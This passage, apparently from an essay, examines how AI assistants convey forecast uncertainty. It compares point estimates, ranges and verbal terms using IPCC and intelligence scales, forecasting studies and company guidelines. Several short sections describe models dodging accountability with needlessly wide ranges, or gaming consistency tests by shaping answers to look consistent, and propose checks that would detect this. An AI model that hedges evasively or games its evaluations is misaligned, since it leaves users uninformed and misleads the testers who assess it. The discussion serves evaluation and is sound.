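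| "About 10%, resting on two similar cases, and one new report could move it to 40%" | The 10% is still debatable, but the charity can see its basis | Which report would matter | Yes, and it can watch for the report | Yes, both the number and the predicted change |
| "Unlikely" | Probably not | The number and the evidence | Only by guessing the number | Only if the word has an agreed definition |

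The two earlier disputes are very weak evidence. If each had a 10% chance of closing the crossing, the probability that neither would close it is 0.9², or 81%. If each had a 40% chance, that probability is still 36%. A charity that hears only "10%" can't know how weak the evidence is.

The range can mislead in a different way, because it leaves out the assistant's best guess. A charity that hears "1% to 40%" may take the midpoint, 20.5%, and spend $10,000 on moving early. If it had heard the assistant's best guess of 10%, it would have waited.

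The explained 10% also gives the charity a third option, which is to move its supplies only if a warning sign is reported. Suppose the sign is border guards packing up their equipment, and the assistant puts the chance of such a report at 15%. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $5,000 (10% of $50,000). Waiting for the report has an expected cost of $3,500, provided there is still time to move the supplies after it appears. That total consists of $1,500 for moving them (15% of $10,000) and $2,000 for the 4% chance that the crossing closes without warning (10% minus 15% × 40%).

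A defender of credal sets could still object that the assistant had no grounds for choosing 10% over 5% or 15%. The assistant could mostly answer this objection by including the range in its explanation. A Bayesian who favors sharp probabilities might find the range unnecessary, but it would add only a few words.

### Separate scales for likelihood and evidence

Some institutions have long asked their experts to report likelihood and evidence separately. One is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. Each likelihood term stands for a range of probabilities. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on the evidence (limited,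 medium or robust) and on how far experts agree (low, medium or high). A confidence level is not meant to be read as a probability.

Under this guidance, authors may not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. They could use it for the fair coin, but for the mystery coin they would have to describe the evidence instead. They must also write a "traceable account" of how they judged the evidence and agreement behind each finding.

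Under the guidance, authors should give a likelihood for an event only if their confidence is high or very high. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report only those two facts. This prevents false precision, but it would leave the charity without the probability it needs to compare with 20%.

American intelligence analysts make a similar distinction. Under *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that oversees the country's intelligence agencies, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, analysts state how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. They may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, in case readers confuse them. IPCC reports often combine the two, as in "very unlikely (high confidence)".

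The intelligence standard is closer to reporting 10% with an explanation. Under it, analysts should name the causes of their uncertainty, such as gaps in what they know, and, where appropriate, the developments that would change their judgment. They should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong.

The two institutions define the same words differently:

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
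|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |

A climate scientist could call the charity's 10% "unlikely", but an intelligence analyst would have to call it "very unlikely". If the charity heard "unlikely" and looked it up in the intelligence standard, it would take the probability to be at least 20% and move its supplies.

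Keeping the two scales apart is hard even for experts. In 2018, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed scientists who were contributing to the IPCC's sixth round of reports. They asked what probability range each of several phrases conveyed, and checked whether the answer lay within the official range:

| Phrase | Answers within the official range |
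|---|---|
| "Likely", high confidence | 50% |
| "Likely", medium confidence | 18% |
| "Very unlikely", high confidence | 42% |
| "Very unlikely", medium confidence | 20% |

With medium confidence, the experts gave ranges that were about three percentage points wider and had ends closer to 50%. Wider ranges are harder to fit inside the official ones, which explains part of the drop. But the experts were treating confidence as information about the probability, which the guidance keeps separate. This may encourage defenders of credal sets, since people who had to express weaker evidence as a range made the range wider.

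Intelligence reports can state confidence without stating likelihood. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes an example, the official American assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The assessment included a chart of likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgments. Two agencies reported high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and a third reported moderate confidence. A reader could easily take that as a difference in probability.

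### How readers take words and ranges

Official definitions help only if readers use them. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and gave the probabilities they thought the authors meant. In every sample, their answers were closer to 50% than the authors intended, even though they could consult the IPCC's table of definitions.

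A second group saw the numerical range next to each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", and came closer to the intended meaning. Fordham University reported that adding the ranges doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms. But Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that only about 40% of answers matched the official definitions. Budescu told them that participants' own opinions about the climate may have influenced their answers.

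Words can also give readers an unintended impression of the evidence. "Unlikely" and "a small probability" can describe the same chance, but "unlikely" draws attention to reasons why the event might not happen. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants, who thought there was less scientific consensus behind an outcome when it was described with a negative term such as "unlikely". In the University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025), Juanchich gives the example of a 20% chance of extreme sea-level rise, which is too serious for communities to ignore, though they might ignore it if they heard that it was "unlikely".

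People who publish forecasts often worry that admitting uncertainty will make others trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 participants, published in 2020. Participants who learned that a figure was uncertain trusted it only slightly less, mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words rather than as a numerical range. The figures were about topics such as immigration and global warming, so the result may not hold for a range as wide as "1% to 40%" for a single event.

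*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how people express doubt to each other. Confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who hedge lasts longer. People tend to prefer giving probabilities in words but receiving them as numbers.

The same review supports the sharp Bayesians' point that listeners usually take round numbers as approximate. But few listeners would guess that "10%" allowed for anything up to 40%. And a model that rounds all its probabilities to multiples of 5 makes well-supported figures look just as approximate as poorly supported ones.

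Language models add another source of misunderstanding, because they may not use these words as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to eleven expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but most gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher probabilities. People's averages for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 85%, while the models' add up to about 96%. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

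A patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore infer a lower risk than the model would give as a number. The evidence is indirect, because the models interpreted isolated words rather than choosing words for an answer. Petridis and colleagues also used only one wording for each set of instructions, and the human averages are decades old.

*Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) uses controlled stories to test whether models choose suitable words for uncertainty, and finds that their performance is limited and not robust. If an assistant adds a number to "unlikely", the reader can at least see what the assistant means.

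### What numbers and ranges add

In 1961, the heads of the American armed forces privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at about 30%. As Friedman and colleagues recount, the military leaders' written advice to President Kennedy described this only as "a fair chance of success", and he took that to mean the odds were good.

Friedman and colleagues measured what such vagueness costs. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015, on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics. They divided the probability scale into bands, moved each forecast to the middle of its band and recalculated the Brier penalties. Three equal bands correspond to low, medium and high confidence. Two correspond to phrases such as "we assess", which convey little more than that a claim is probably true. The average penalty rose as follows:

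| Forecasters | Seven official intelligence bands | Seven equal bands | Three equal bands | Two equal bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their penalties rose by such large percentages partly because they were so small to begin with. A forecaster who gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen has a penalty of 0.0004. Moving the forecast to 25%, the middle of the lower half of the scale, raises the penalty to 0.0625, 156 times as much. Superforecasters' median increases were smaller, at 1.7%, 10.2%, 54.7% and 141.7%.

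This study is strong evidence for giving a number instead of a vague phrase. Even untrained forecasters' numbers contained information that rounding destroyed, although critics had argued that world politics is too complex for precise probabilities to mean anything. The study is much weaker evidence against ranges, because no forecaster reported one and the widths of the rounding bands didn't depend on how much a forecaster knew about the question. A user who receives a best guess along with a range loses no information to rounding.

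The results also suggest that fine distinctions matter less when a forecaster knows less, since untrained people lost the least. But this compares groups of people rather than questions with more or less evidence. Forecasters also made their predictions an average of only 76 days before the questions closed, so the study can't show how useful precision is for events years away.

Lyon provides some evidence that ranges are also useful. He recruited 350 people online to answer 30 questions about future events, from economics to the Academy Awards. For each event, they gave a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess. Lyon then averaged the best guesses, weighting each by 1 minus the width of its range.

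Suppose Ann gives an event 10%, with a range of 5% to 15%, and Bob gives it 40%, with a range of 10% to 90%. The plain average of their guesses is 25%. If Ann's guess gets a weight of 0.9 and Bob's gets 0.2, the average is about 15%.

Weighting the best guesses by the width of their ranges lowered the Brier penalty by an average of 7.6% compared with the plain average (95% confidence interval 4.2% to 11.1%). Replacing the best guesses with the midpoints of the ranges reduced the gain to 4.8%, so the best guess and the range each contained information that the other did not. Participants gave useful ranges even though they received a flat $1.

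Part of Lyon's gain may have another explanation. Narrow ranges may go with extreme best guesses, as with language models' stated ranges. Giving those guesses more weight would push the average towards 0 or 1. The team behind the tournament that Friedman and colleagues studied improved its pooled forecasts by deliberately pushing them in that direction. The result also comes from a single experiment, which Lyon says someone should repeat.

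### When a range becomes an evasion

A forecaster who always reports "0% to 100%" can never be wrong, because that range covers every outcome. "1% to 40%" is almost as safe. Ranges could therefore let developers avoid blame or let models avoid the penalties for mistakes in training. People also hedge for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as politeness or fear of being held responsible, and models learn from what people write.

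A system can answer factual questions more accurately by being vague. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, sample many answers to a question and group them by meaning. Starting with the most common answer, they add similar ones to form larger and larger sets, and a model writes a claim to cover each set. A model asked for the largest city in the United States might wrongly answer "Los Angeles", but "a coastal city" would be correct because it also covers New York. By giving less specific answers, a model with 7 billion parameters beat the much larger GPT-4o on factual accuracy.

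Jiang and colleagues limit this vagueness by using questions with known answers to decide how specific a claim can be for a chosen error rate. This works because an answer like "a coastal city" can be false. Neither outcome of a single event would contradict a probability range such as "1% to 40%", so a developer can't use the same method to decide how wide to make the range.

Systems should be allowed to give wide ranges, because sometimes they have almost no evidence. But they should have to give a best guess with every range, so that there is always at least one answer that can be checked against what happens. Users can also ask for comparisons, since an assistant that can't put a useful range on the closure may still have good grounds for thinking it less likely than a closure at another crossing where troops are gathering.

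An AI agent's actions may also show whether it is being evasive. If it reports "0% to 100%" for the closure but plans every delivery through the crossing, with no backup route, it is acting as if closure were improbable. Either it is withholding something or its plan is careless. This check is rough, because a choice shows only whether the agent's probability is above or below some threshold, and an agent could add a backup route just to look consistent.

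### Checks that need no score for ranges

The simplest check is to score the best guess with the Brier score and ignore the range. This rewards honest best guesses, but it takes many questions to distinguish a better system from a worse one. Suppose the true chance of each event is 10%, and one system reports 10% while another reports 20%. The better system's average penalty is lower by only 0.01, and a tester would need about 144 independent questions for that difference to reach twice its standard error. The system can also attach any range to its best guess without affecting its score.

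A tester can reword the question and see whether the answer stays the same. She can also ask for the probability that the crossing will stay open, which should be 60% to 99% if the range for closure is 1% to 40%. These tests detect answers that depend on the wording, but they can't show that a stable answer is right, because a system that always answered "0% to 100%" would pass them.

Petridis and colleagues ran a related test with words, and their results show why such tests need a baseline. They gave a model a number from 0 to 100, asked for a word to describe it, and then separately asked what number the word meant. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was 4.5 points from the original number, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 6.6 points away. A model that ignored the number and always answered 50 would be off by only 25 points on average, and four of the 19 models did worse than that.

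A tester can also add invented cases to the prompt and see whether the range narrows, as GPT-5 mini's did in the letter-shifting task. With s set to 4/3, Walley's imprecise beta model gives a range of 0% to 40% after two disputes without a closure, which is close to the assistant's own range. After ten such disputes, the model gives 0% to 12%.

A model could pass this test by giving narrower ranges whenever the prompt is longer. To detect this, the tester should also add irrelevant text of the same length, which should not change the range, and conflicting evidence, which may widen it. A model that passes may still narrow its range around the wrong value.

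A tester can check the resilience of the explained 10% by asking what probability the assistant would give if it learned that the guards were packing up. The tester then gives it that report in a new conversation, where it can't see its earlier answer. If it predicted 40% but now says 15%, its account of its own uncertainty was wrong.

The answers must also be consistent with each other. Suppose a system gives closure a 10% probability now, and 40% if a certain report appears. It can't give the report more than a 25% chance of appearing, because otherwise the probability of the report and closure both happening would exceed 10%. If it gives the report a 15% chance, then learning that there is no such report should lower the probability of closure to about 4.7%.

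A system could still be consistently wrong, for example by predicting that it will overreact to rumours and then doing so. Outcomes can reveal this if there are enough similar questions. When a sharp Bayesian revises her probability, she expects her Brier penalty to fall by the average square of the revision. In the charity's case, that is

0.15 × 0.30² + 0.85 × 0.053² ≈ 0.016,

so her expected penalty should fall from 0.090 to about 0.074. If a system makes revisions of this size but its average penalty barely falls, it is reacting to noise.

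A system could also game the check by choosing its own example. It could say, "An official announcement of the closure would move me to 99%," but that is true of almost any forecast and doesn't show how much evidence there is. The tester should choose the new evidence herself, or ask the system for the most informative report that has a reasonable chance of appearing.

Of the tasks discussed here, only those with known chances can be used to check the endpoints of a range. For Lyon's urn of black, red and blue balls, the right range for drawing blue was 0 to 0.7. Someone who reports 0 to 1 is withholding information, while someone who reports 0.2 to 0.5 is claiming too much. These tasks are also the best way to catch a system that gives needlessly wide ranges to avoid being wrong.

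A model may have learned urn puzzles from textbooks, so testers need to vary the numbers and disguise the set-up. A model might also give perfect ranges for urns but poor ones for border disputes, because urn puzzles don't require it to decide which earlier cases are relevant or how far to trust each report.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. Its 2025 versions ranked outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By default, models were to express uncertainty in conversational language and avoid percentages unless the user asked for them.

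That ranking suits factual questions better than forecasts, because a forecast of "10%" is neither right nor wrong when the crossing closes. Preferring ordinary language makes conversation more natural, but it encourages answers like "unlikely", which readers may take to mean a different number from the one intended. To get a percentage, the charity would have to know to ask for one.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 gives more general guidance. Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning, and should generally avoid being deliberately vague. An assistant that followed these principles would have good reason to mention the two earlier disputes, and would not answer "0% to 100%" just to be safe. But the principles don't specify whether the charity should receive a number, a range or a word, so "unlikely" and "about 10%"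 could both comply.

Neither company gives its models a fixed vocabulary for probability like those of the IPCC and the American intelligence agencies. When a model uses the word "unlikely", there is therefore no agreed, published range that users can look up or testers can check it against.
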